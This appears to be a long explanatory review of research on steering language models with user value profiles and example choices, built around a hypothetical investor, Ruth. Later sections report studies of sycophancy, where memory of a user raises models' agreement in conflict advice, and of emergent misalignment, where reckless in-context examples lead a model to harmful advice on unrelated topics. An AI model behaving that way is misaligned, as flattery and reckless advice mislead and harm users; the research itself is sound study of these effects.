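Someone who has a record of a person's choices but no profile can ask a language model to write a profile from the record. The profile can't contain more evidence about the person than the record does, but it may be easier to use and check. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information is lost when a record is turned into a profile.

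Sorensen and colleagues used one model, the encoder, to turn some of a person's past ratings into a profile of the values behind them. A second model, the decoder, predicted the person's other ratings from that profile. The ratings covered opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. The researchers trained separate decoders to use the profile, the original ratings, the person's demographics or no information about the person, and tested them on people who weren't in the training data.

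They define usable information as the fall in the decoder's average prediction error:

usable information = H(rating | question) − H(rating | question, person)

H is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the person's real rating. As an invented example, suppose a decoder typically gives the real rating a probability of 0.50 with no information about the person, 0.60 with past ratings and 0.57 with a profile. The ratings then provide ln(0.60/0.50) = 0.18 of usable information and the profile provides ln(0.57/0.50) = 0.13, so the profile keeps 72% of the usable information in the ratings.

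In the study, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the predictive information in the original ratings on each of the four largest datasets. The ratings themselves were generally the best predictors, followed by profiles and then demographics. Demographics usually added little, but on American opinion polls they predicted better than the profiles because political affiliation was so informative. Profiles and demographics together generally predicted better than either alone.

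A profile shared by many people can still keep most of the information. When Sorensen and colleagues assigned everyone in the opinion polls and one toxicity dataset to one of eight shared profiles, predictions were about as good as with individual profiles. Two shared profiles kept 51% of the usable information on the polls and 60% on the toxicity dataset. Much of what a profile conveys on these datasets seems to be which broad group a person belongs to.

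The main advantage of a profile over the ratings is that people can read and edit it. To test whether the decoder read the words in their ordinary sense, Sorensen and colleagues asked Gemini to match two profiles to the two sets of predictions the decoder had made from them. Gemini was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. However, they chose pairs of profiles whose predictions differed a lot, and the judge was a model, so Ruth might find her own profile harder to interpret. They also warn that several sets of values can explain the same ratings, and the encoder may then choose among them arbitrarily. The obvious remedy is to ask Ruth to correct the profile.

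Training probably explains why this result differs from the failure of lottery examples. Each decoder had been trained on thousands of other people's ratings, so it had learned how to use the examples in its prompt, whereas the models in the lottery test were given someone's choices without any such training. The ranking by Sorensen and colleagues therefore shows how much a trained decoder can extract from each kind of information, and an ordinary model may get less from the examples.

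A few choices can be enough to write a useful profile. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo pick one answer from each pair according to five invented user profiles. They then had it reconstruct each profile from some of those choices, and a smaller model used the reconstruction to predict other choices.

| Information given to the smaller model | Accuracy |
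| --- | --- |
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile written from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile written from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile written from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| True profile | 80.3% |

Two choices provided 40% of the true profile's benefit and 32 provided 85%, although for one of the five users 32 choices provided only about half. The test favours profiles because a written profile determined every choice, and real preferences may not fit so neatly into a paragraph.

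### Using both

*Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023), an early test using real people's survey answers, found a modest gain from combining the two kinds of information. Hwang and colleagues asked GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) to predict how individual Americans had answered Pew survey questions. The prompt could include the person's demographics, political ideology and some of their other survey answers. The researchers rewrote these answers as statements such as "I attend gun shows sometimes", so they were partway between a profile and worked examples.

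| Information in the prompt | Exact answers predicted |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% |
| 3 most relevant past opinions | 51% |
| 8 most relevant past opinions | 52% |
| Demographics, ideology and up to 16 past opinions | 51% |
| Demographics, ideology and 8 most relevant past opinions | 54% |

Hwang and colleagues found that three relevant opinions did as well as a description plus up to 16 opinions not selected for relevance. Adding the description to eight relevant opinions gained only two points. The value of past opinions also depended on the topic. Adding them to the description raised accuracy from 51% to 63% on guns, but lowered it from 49% to 48% on automation.

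The most detailed evidence comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money, then answered the same questions again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 imitates each participant from different kinds of information. An interview is much like a long biography in the person's own words, and survey answers resemble worked examples, so a prompt that combines them is close to one with both a profile and examples. Park and colleagues left the questions they used for scoring out of the survey prompts.

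| Information in the prompt | Social survey, answers matched | Economic games, average error (0–1 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Participant's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Always giving the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3% of the survey answers, so demographics and the short self-description were almost no help in identifying individuals. The interview and the survey answers were equally useful overall, but the interview helped more with questions about work, religion and well-being, while the survey answers helped more with questions about attitudes. This may be why using both added more than three points.

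An interview keeps most of its value when it is heavily cut. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, a model prompted with the rest still matched 67.1% of answers. With bullet-point summaries of the full interviews, it matched 68.7%. A few pages about Ruth's life could therefore be nearly as useful as a two-hour conversation, if they contain specific facts. The participants' own short self-descriptions worked no better than demographics.

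None of this information improved predictions in the economic games, the part of the study closest to Ruth's lotteries. Every prompt did about as well as predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not show how they act when money is at stake. They propose adding hypothetical decisions about dividing money, which would give the model relevant worked examples, but they haven't tested this.

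Interviews outperformed demographics in both versions of the study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) summarises the original results as a percentage of participants' own consistency, with about 85% for interviews and 70% for demographics. With Claude Opus 5.5, the corresponding figures are 87% and 76%. The gap is somewhat smaller, perhaps because the newer model makes better use of demographics or because the scored questions changed. The same team used the same participants, so this supports the result across models but isn't an independent replication.

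### When the profile and the examples conflict

Suppose Ruth's profile contains a rule against taking any gamble that pays less than four times the sure amount, but her record includes one she took at three times. The threshold may be wrong, or she may have had a reason that isn't in either source. The model can't determine which explanation is right, and it will often answer without pointing out the conflict.

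Hwang and colleagues found that a single example can reverse a correct prediction based on a profile. The question was whether "supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement" described a person well. Given the person's demographics and ideology, which included being Black and a Democrat, GPT-3 correctly predicted "Describes me well". Adding a past opinion, that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe the person well, flipped the prediction. The researchers list this among the most common errors and attribute it to the wording, since the past opinion contained the text of one of the answer options. GPT-3 might also have inferred that someone who rejects one cause would reject the other. Rewording the opinion as "She opposes some LGBT rights campaigns" would help separate the two explanations.

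A model can also keep its default preference even when the prompt clearly states a different one. Pitis and colleagues told models that they wanted examples of bad answers and that worse answers should get higher ratings. On one benchmark, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B still preferred the normally better answer 87% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4 Turbo.

Most research on conflicting prompts tests one instruction against another, so it gives only indirect guidance on profiles and examples. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed contradictory instructions in realistic text, such as a long system prompt or a page of saved notes. In 25 of 26 model configurations, the model followed the later instruction more than half the time. Short tests can hide this effect. For example, gpt-oss followed an operator's instruction placed first in 76% to 85% of bare tests, but in only 46% to 70%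 of tests with realistic text. If the same pattern holds for examples, a model could follow the choices listed in a prompt over a profile placed above them. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the related problem of examples that contradict one another as underexplored.

A researcher can measure how much weight a model gives to a profile and to examples by making the two conflict. Suppose the model takes the sure $1,000 with probability 0.60 by default, 0.90 with Ruth's profile and 0.30 with a gambler's examples. In log odds, the profile adds 1.79 and the examples subtract 1.25. If the two effects simply add up, a prompt with both should give a probability of 0.72. A result near 0.90 would mean that the model mostly ignores the examples, and one near 0.30 that it mostly ignores the profile. The profile should come first in half the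 prompts and the examples first in the other half. Otherwise, a preference for whatever comes last would look like a preference for one kind of evidence. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), which concerns two persona instructions with equal authority, recommends that evaluations also check whether rewording the prompt changes which instruction the model follows.

### A rule for choosing

A short profile is a good starting point when the person can state the preference as a trade-off. In the lottery study, cautious and aggressive prompts shifted the preferences that all six models expressed. The person can also correct a profile before anyone uses it. Demographics are a poor substitute for a stated preference unless the choice is closely tied to politics or group membership.

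If there is only a record of choices, a model can draft a profile from it for the person to correct. The choices are worth keeping as well, because even good profiles lost up to 30% of the usable information in the ratings. The original choices may predict better than the profile, particularly with a model trained to use them.

Examples are worth adding to a profile when the exact threshold matters or when the person makes exceptions that are hard to put into words. Three to eight are enough for a first attempt, provided they involve the same kind of decision the model will face. For Ruth, that means lotteries near her fourfold threshold, not survey answers about her attitude to money. If an example contradicts the profile, it is best to ask her about it. If she can't be asked, the prompt should specify which source takes priority and put that source last.

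The next step is to compare the profile, the examples and the combination on held-out choices, and to keep the shortest prompt unless a longer one is clearly better. If two prompts give different answers on 10% of questions, a two-point difference in accuracy, like the one from adding a description to eight past opinions, reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,000 questions. Ruth won't answer that many. With the 50 or so choices she might make, only a gain of about nine points or more would stand out from chance, so a smaller gain is a weak reason to make the prompt longer.

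## Checking whether the effect carries to other tasks

Suppose Ruth's profile passes every test so far. The model takes the sure $1,000, turns down the sure $50 and switches near $625. Those questions were all lotteries, but an assistant that manages Ruth's money will also have to choose her insurance, decide when to sell her house and answer questions that have nothing to do with risk. A conditioned preference transfers when it appears on a task that the profile or examples did not cover. Ruth would want her risk preference to transfer to the choice of insurance, but not to a question about whether she was rude to her neighbour.

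### A graded test

A good test starts with tasks similar to the original questions, then uses less similar ones at each step. The last step checks whether the effect is absent.

| Step | Example for Ruth | What success shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New wording | She holds a ticket that pays $5,000 if a coin lands heads, and a friend offers her $1,000 for it | The effect doesn't depend on words such as "sure" |
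| New topic | She can keep her teaching job or take one that pays more but may not last | The effect isn't limited to lotteries |
| New answer format | She has to decide how much of $10,000 to put into shares | The effect isn't limited to picking a letter |
| Longer decision | Each week she can accept an offer for her house or wait for another | The preference lasts when one choice affects the next |
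| Questions the preference shouldn't affect | She can have a guaranteed payment now or a larger guaranteed one next month | The profile changed her attitude to risk and little else |

Every step needs the same three prompts as before: no profile, Ruth's profile and the opposite profile. The effect of the stated preference is half the difference in log odds between the two profiles, which was 1.20 on the original lotteries. If the same calculation gives 1.10 with new wording and 0.60 for the job question, about half of the effect carried over to the new topic. This comparison is fair only if both sets of questions are close calls for the model and have similar stakes.

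Log odds don't apply when the answer is an amount. Instead, the researcher can write four or five profiles, from very cautious to very bold, and check that the model's answers put them in the same order in the share question as in the lotteries.

Both caution and impatience should make a seller accept a lower offer, so the house sale needs to be paired with the guaranteed-payment question. If Ruth's profile also makes the model take the smaller, earlier guaranteed payment, the profile has changed the model's patience, and the house sale is no longer good evidence about risk.

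Showing that a profile has no effect takes a lot of data. Suppose the model is evenly split on a question that the profile shouldn't influence. To rule out a shift of more than five percentage points with 95% confidence, the researcher needs about 770 answers under each prompt, preferably spread over many questions. With 20 answers, a shift of 25 points could easily go unnoticed.

### From sharing money to searching for a job

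Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tried to steer open-weight models in a simple game and in a longer decision. In the game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot and keeps the rest, or keeps everything if B refuses. A selfish Player A therefore offers nothing. Most models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot. Gemma 3 offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

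The size of the offer depended heavily on the model's role in the game. Llama 4 Scout recommended an offer of about 1% when it was advising Player A, but offered about 46% when it was playing as A.

To estimate how much each model disliked inequality, Cook and colleagues used a formula based on work by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If A offers a share p of the pot, the value of the outcome to A is:

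v(p) = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is what A keeps. The second is a penalty for keeping more than B gets, and the third is a penalty for keeping less. (Fehr and Schmidt used the two letters the other way round, and this β has nothing to do with the β in the random utility model.) For a $100 pot, these are the values of three possible offers:

| α | Offer nothing | Offer $20 | Offer $50 | Best of the three |
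| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.17 | $83 | $70 | $50 | Nothing |
| 0.42 | $58 | $55 | $50 | Nothing |
| 1.48 | −$48 | −$9 | $50 | $50 |

Below an equal split, each extra dollar A offers costs A one dollar and reduces the penalty by 2α dollars. A's best offer is therefore nothing when α is below 0.5 and half the pot when it is above. Converted from logarithms, Cook and colleagues' estimates of α are 0.17 for Maverick and between about 1.5 and 3.7 for the other eight models they could fit. Gemma 3 always gave the same answer, so they couldn't estimate its parameters. The human averages they cite for the two penalties are 0.42 and 0.49, so most of these models look much more averse to inequality than people are.

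Some of this apparent fairness may come from confusing the game with the better-known ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here a refusal would give Phi 4 the whole pot. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the models' knowledge of economics may influence their choices, but didn't try to isolate that influence.

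They then described the same decision as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at full price. Offers generally moved toward zero, and both Llama 4 models always offered nothing. The models' written reasoning suggested that the new description lowered offers partly by steering the models away from the research literature on sharing games.

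On the graded test, the models' fairness did not carry over to a new topic. But a person with a consistent sense of fairness might split a windfall and still refuse the discount, since few people would expect a trader to give money to an institutional buyer. A researcher has to decide in advance where a preference ought to apply, because otherwise almost any result could count as success.

Personas had less influence than the currency story. Cook and colleagues tested 60 fictional Americans from a public dataset, varying the wording and placement of each description, and collected about 25,000 offers per model. Differences between personas explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but only 1% to 6% for the other six models. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant, it offered 45% of the pot and cited the accountant's analytical training as the reason. It used the persona's vocabulary,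 but its offer was close to what it would have given without the persona.

The descriptions covered things like age, job and home town and didn't ask for any particular attitude to sharing, so this isn't strong evidence against preference profiles. The percentages also leave out any change common to all the personas. Gemma 3 offered nothing as itself and something under the personas, but the 65% reflects only the differences between personas. Facts that bear directly on a choice can have a much larger effect. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 had an average risk score of 17.5 as a rich gambler, 40.2 as a middle-class one and 63.4 as a poor one.

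Activation steering gave the clearest case of transfer. Cook and colleagues built a steering vector for each model from pairs of prompts about the currency trade that differed by a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". The vector had little effect in that task, since the models already offered almost nothing, but in the original game it moved offers considerably in both directions. Even Gemma 3 offered more equal shares when the steering was very strong.

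The longer decision was a job search. Each day an unemployed worker receives a benefit and a wage offer. The worker can accept the wage permanently or wait for another offer the next day. The rule for accepting is:

w/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δE[v(w′)]

Here w is the daily wage, b is the daily benefit and δ is the value today of a dollar paid tomorrow. The left side is the value of earning w forever. The right side is today's benefit plus the discounted average value of tomorrow's offer, w′, if the worker makes the best choice in response.

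As a small example, suppose the benefit is $50 and each day's offer is equally likely to be $100 or $200. Today's offer is $100:

| Value today of $1 tomorrow (δ) | Accept $100 | Wait a day and accept the next offer | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.20 | $125 | $87.50 | Accept |
| $0.50 | $200 | $200 | Either |
| $0.90 | $1,000 | $1,400 | Wait |

A worker who turns down $100 must value tomorrow's dollar at more than 50 cents. (A patient worker would gain even more by holding out for $200, but would make the same choice.) Cook and colleagues offered each model a range of wages and calculated δ from the lowest one it would accept. In their version, a random event could end the process on any day, which gives a worker another reason not to wait.

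The answers were much less orderly than in the sharing game. Nearly every model sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, and Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost any wage. Gemma 3 almost always had a clear minimum wage, and 874 of its 1,080 minimum wages fitted some value of δ, compared with only 273 of 618 for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus.

The average δ was mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at 0.8, $100 promised in a week would be worth only $21 today, a much steeper discount than people usually apply. The estimates varied for the same model and prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 in nearly every case.

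Changing the description had no consistent effect. Compared with a version about selling a financial asset, the job-search version raised δ by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. Personas explained only 1% of the variation in Gemma 3's job-search answers, compared with 65% in the sharing game. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because benefits and wages also varied between job-search questions and left less of the variation for personas to explain. Steering vectors for patience and for risk tolerance moved Phi 4 across a wide range of values, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength.

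Cook and colleagues conclude that models' preferences are easier to steer in simple decisions than in complex ones. Their results fit this conclusion, but when they changed the task, they also changed the preference from fairness to patience, which may be harder to steer. A cleaner test would measure patience in a single choice between $100 now and $150 next month, then measure it again in the job search with the same profile.

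### Naming an attitude to risk and acting on it

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on increasingly hard tasks while keeping each person's risk preference the same. They used 400 fictional people, each described in about 125 words. In the simplest task, the model classified each person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. In the next, it acted as that person and divided $10 between shares and government bonds. In the hardest, it compared gambles with lists of guaranteed amounts.

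| Result | Llama, men | Llama, women | OLMo, men | OLMo, women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16.0% | 90.0% |
| Amount put into shares, out of $10 | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| Attitude to gains in gambles (α) | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |

The last row comes from a utility function in which a gain of x dollars is worth x^α. An α above 1 means an attraction to risk. The models classified most women as cautious and most men as something else, but made almost the same choices between gambles for both groups. Differences between age groups also disappeared in these choices.

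Liu, Yang and Tam suggest that the models couldn't handle complex decisions that depend on who is choosing. The lists of sure amounts may also have been too coarse to show some differences. One gamble paid $200 with a 30% chance and $100 otherwise, and the two sure amounts just below its average payoff of $130 were about $126 and $112. Under the relative-risk-aversion formula from the lottery study, a moderately cautious person (ρ = 1) would value this gamble at $123, and a much more cautious one (ρ = 3) at $114. Both would accept $126 and refuse $112, so they would give the same answers.

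The classification results may also reflect differences other than gender. Liu, Yang and Tam count them as a success because they match earlier research, which found that women are more risk-averse than men on average. But another language model wrote the descriptions, and it may have given men and women different jobs and hobbies. To measure the effect of gender, the researchers would have had to change only the gender in each description.

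They then used DPO to train each model to prefer statements that matched a person's supposed attitude, such as enjoying risky bets, with the model's own classifications as labels. They tested the trained models on gambles with new people to see whether the training carried over from statements to choices. The clearest changes were in λ, the weight given to losses compared with gains. Llama's λ fell from 0.42 to 0.16 for people described as bold about both gains and losses, and rose from 0.32 to 0.55 for people described as cautious about both.

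Both changes were in the right direction, but the cautious people the model played still didn't behave cautiously. A λ of 0.55 means that losses count for less than gains of the same size, the opposite of ordinary loss aversion. Their attitude to gains hardly changed, with α falling from 1.220 to 1.212.

The final version, by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), adds a metric, the Risk Disparity Score, to judge whether a model's answers show a suitable level of risk aversion for each person. It also tests in-context learning alongside DPO. The improvement it reports is in the loss parameters and comes from DPO. The models' performance still declined from the simple decisions to the complex ones.

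### Effects where there should be none

A profile can affect a model's answers too much as well as too little. *Evaluating AI for Finance* (2025) tested whether models could score a client's appetite for investment risk. The scores changed when the researchers altered the client's country or gender, which shouldn't affect the calculation. GPT-4o gave higher risk scores to profiles from Nigeria and Indonesia. None of the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models tested kept its scores consistent across regions and demographic groups.

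Whether an effect counts as unwanted spread depends on the purpose of the prompt. Liu, Yang and Tam treat a difference between men and women as realistic. That is reasonable for simulating a population, since the simulation should reproduce average differences between groups. The same difference would be an error in financial advice, since an adviser shouldn't assume that Ruth is cautious because she is a woman.

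Information about a user can also make a model more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. The students made 90 requests each on average, producing about 34,000 tokens of conversation. The researchers then put this history, or a memory profile based on it, into the prompts of five models and asked them for advice on personal conflicts. Another model judged whether the advice suggested the user had done anything wrong.

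Compared with no context, a memory profile raised agreement with the user by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout, but the full conversation raised its agreement by 25%. GPT-5.1, the most recent of the five, showed no significant change with either. If Ruth's assistant remembers that she is careful with money, it may also become less willing to tell her that she was rude to her neighbour.

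Some of the increase in agreement had nothing to do with the user. Synthetic conversations that didn't come from the users raised agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without this control, all of Llama's 25% rise would have seemed to come from personal information.

Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political topics, and the students rated how well the explanations reflected their views. The ratings rose only when the model could infer those views from the conversation, by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred students' views at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. Here the context did seem to work by giving the model information about the student.

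The effects of worked examples can spread much further. In emergent misalignment, a narrow set of bad examples leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw this in models trained on such examples. Afonin and colleagues later reported it with examples in a prompt, and explained it as a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context.

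Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested how much the effect of examples depends on the way a prompt presents them. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight pieces of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports, and presented the same advice either as earlier answers that the model was implicitly invited to continue or as documents for it to consult. The model then answered 64 questions on broader subjects. Presenting the advice as earlier answers raised the share of harmful replies by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. With the documents, fewer than 1% of replies were harmful.

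Some of the 64 questions were about money and physical danger, where a reckless answer might not show that the effect carries far. On the 35 questions furthest from those subjects, the rates were 28.6% and 1.1% for finance, and 31.4% and 1.4% for sports. For a question about loneliness after moving abroad, Gemini recommended cutting off the person's existing social support when it had been given the reckless examples, but suggested learning the language and getting to know people gradually when it had been given the documents.

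Other models behaved differently. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of 10.9 points for finance, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.5 showed none. More examples didn't always widen the gap. Gemini's finance gap was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts as the model refused more often. The formula from Bigelow and colleagues predicts a steady rise, but it has no term for refusals.

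Ruth's lottery choices are harmless, and nobody has shown that examples like hers affect other tasks this way. But the experiment suggests presenting her eight choices first as the model's earlier answers and then as a record of what a client did, and testing the model each time on both lotteries and unrelated questions. The record would be the better format if it keeps the effect on lotteries and reduces the effect on the unrelated questions.

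### Why an effect carries over

There are at least three explanations for transfer. The model might infer a general disposition from Ruth's profile or choices and then answer everything as a cautious person would. It might copy a surface pattern, such as picking any option described as certain. Or it might treat the profile as an instruction and apply it only where it plainly fits. These explanations predict different answers once the questions move away from the original lotteries:

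| Question | General disposition | Surface pattern | Instruction applied where it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The $1,000 lottery, without the word "sure" | More cautious | No change | More cautious |
| A "guaranteed" $50 or the $5,000 gamble | Takes the gamble | Takes the $50 | Takes the gamble |
| A risky medical treatment for Ruth | More cautious | Depends on the wording | No change |
| An unfamiliar restaurant or her usual one | More likely to pick the usual one | No change | No change |
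| The $1,000 lottery for Ruth's bold nephew | Perhaps more cautious | More cautious if the words match | No change |

The predictions are for a profile that mentions only money. If the profile included a sentence about Ruth's health, it would cover the medical question, and the answer would no longer show whether the model was expressing a disposition or following an instruction.

Copying can't easily explain Gemini's advice about loneliness, because the financial examples contained nothing it could have reused. The advice looks more like general recklessness. But when Liu, Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to continue the pattern, examples of harmful advice led to harmful replies 54.3% of the time, and examples of safe advice never did. They point out that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same result, since a model told to continue good behaviour should behave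 well. Their experiment shows when the spread occurs but doesn't identify the mechanism.

Other results suggest a narrower effect. Wang and colleagues found that training on lotteries had limited influence on non-financial risks, and in the job search Gemma 3 hardly responded to personas that had changed its offers in the sharing game. A failure to transfer is hard to interpret because the model may have treated the preference as irrelevant, or it may have been unable to work out what a cautious person would do. Asking it directly what Ruth would prefer can help. If it describes the cautious choice correctly but doesn't make it, it has the information but isn't using it in the decision.

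A more direct test is to add the sentence "This applies only to decisions about Ruth's savings" to the profile. If the model uses the profile as an instruction, the added sentence should remove any extra caution the profile caused about medical treatment without weakening its effect on lotteries. If the medical answers stay just as cautious, the model probably represents Ruth as cautious in general, and the added sentence doesn't change that. The comparison prompt should include an irrelevant sentence of similar length, in case adding any sentence weakens the profile's effect.

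## Checking whether the effect holds in other models

Ruth's profile might work on every kind of decision in one model and fail in another. The developer of her assistant will probably replace the underlying model at some point, and a researcher who has tested one model may want to draw a conclusion about language models in general. Both need to give the same profile to other models and compare the results.

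### Making the comparison fair

Every model should get the same questions, but a question that is a close call for one model can be easy for another. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on choices between gambles, without any personas, and found two groups. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of someone who always picks the higher average payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. Their choices also depended much more on the order of the options, on whether the prompt described outcomes as gains or losses, and on whether it asked for an explanation.

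The $1,000 lottery could therefore be a poor question for a reasoning model. Suppose the model takes the sure amount once in 1,000 answers, and Ruth's profile multiplies the odds by six, as in the earlier example. With the profile, the model would take the sure amount about six times in 1,000. A researcher who asked the question ten times under each prompt would probably see the model choose the gamble every time and conclude that the profile had no effect.

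A range of sure amounts solves this problem. The researcher finds the smallest amount each model accepts in place of the gamble, with and without the profile. Ruth's own minimum is $625. These are invented results for two models:

| Model | Minimum without a profile | Minimum with Ruth's profile | Distance from Ruth's $625 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversational | $1,000 | $700 | $75 |
| Reasoning | $2,500 | $1,200 | $575 |

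The reasoning model moved more than four times as far, so it looks more steerable. But the conversational model would still serve Ruth better, because it started and ended closer to her preferences.

Prompt format can also change a model's default by more than a persona does. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three instruction-tuned models replied to 200 posts from people seeking emotional support, and a classifier scored the warmth and concern in each reply from 0 to 2. Each model received the posts both as plain text and in its own chat format, which adds the markers that normally surround a user's message. With the chat format, the average score rose from 0.86 to 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.14 to 1.37 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 1.03 to 1.47 for Mistral 7B. The two runs served different purposes, so other settings may have contributed. Even so, Mistral's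 rise of 0.44 is larger than the effect of telling it to be cynical. Each model should get the format its developers trained it to use, with the profile's wording and position kept the same across models.

Researchers should count refusals separately for each model. Ge and colleagues calculated shares from valid replies only, which would be misleading if a profile made some models refuse more often than others. A hosting service can also block a prompt before the model answers, in which case researchers can't tell how the model would have responded. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, the GPT-4.1 gambling experiment, had to drop a planned fourth persona, an "explorer", because Microsoft's content filter flagged the prompt.

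The controls also have to be the same for every model. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) pairs a risk-seeking persona with a cautious one and with unrelated ones, such as a punctual person. If the punctual persona makes one model more cautious and leaves another unchanged, comparing their raw shifts under Ruth's profile would be misleading. The paper's main risk-seeking prompt also avoids superlatives and words of degree. A prompt that says someone always gambles could push every model to the same extreme and hide the differences between them.

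For worked examples, the researcher should compare whole curves, since the formula from Bigelow and colleagues needed different values for each model.

### Room to move in both directions

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) measured steerability as the percentage of a model's statements that supported the persona's stance, as judged by GPT-4. This early measure did not account for the model's default stance.

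Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, built a benchmark that subtracts the default. The system prompt lists one or more statements as principles, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work". The model then says whether it would make other statements about the same trait, half of which fit the trait and half of which contradict it. The score for one direction is:

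index = [d(default, extreme) − d(conditioned, extreme)] / d(extreme, opposite extreme)

Here d is the distance between two distributions of answers, and an extreme is the model's score if every answer pointed the same way. The index is roughly the change in the share of answers that fit the requested direction. If a model's answers fit a trait 80% of the time by default, 95% after a prompt for the trait and 35% after a prompt against it, the indices are about 0.15 and 0.45.

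Whether the model looks easier to steer toward the trait or away from it depends on the scale. In percentage points, it moved three times as far away from the trait (45 points) as toward it (15 points). But it had 80 points of room to move away and only 20 to move toward, so it used 56% of the available room in the first direction and 75% in the second. In log odds, the shifts are 2.01 away from the trait and 1.56 toward it.

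Miehling and colleagues tested six models on 32 traits. These are the average results for traits of personality and preference, with one statement in the prompt:

| Model | Toward the trait | Away from the trait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Granite 7B | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Granite 13B | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Phi-3 medium | 0.23 | 0.45 |

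All six models moved further away from the traits than toward them. For Llama 3, its default preferences could explain much of this difference. To move 0.66 away, it must have started at least 0.66 of the way toward the traits on average, so it could move at most 0.34 further toward them. It moved 0.20, which is at least 59% of the room it had.

Miehling and colleagues conclude that larger models are more steerable. The larger Phi-3 and Granite models moved further than the smaller ones, but size can't be the only cause, because both 8-billion-parameter Llama models moved much further than the 13-billion-parameter Granite. All six are small models from 2024 or earlier. The test is a questionnaire, so a model can do well by restating its prompt.

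### The same persona in different models

Ha and colleagues tested ten short personas, such as "You are a cynical person", on Llama, Qwen and Mistral. One classifier scored emotional reaction, the warmth or concern in a reply, and another scored interpretation, which means showing an understanding of what the person is going through. The table gives a selection of the changes, measured against replies to "You are a person":

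| Persona | Measure | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cynical person | Emotional reaction | −0.550 | −0.735 | −0.385 |
| Empathetic person | Emotional reaction | +0.175 | +0.095 | +0.155 |
| Engineer | Emotional reaction | −0.175 | −0.270 | −0.125 |
| Cynical person | Interpretation | −0.330 | +0.060 | +0.090 |
| Black person | Interpretation | +0.480 | −0.060 | +0.050 |
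| Psychotherapist | Interpretation | −0.270 | +0.200 | +0.040 |

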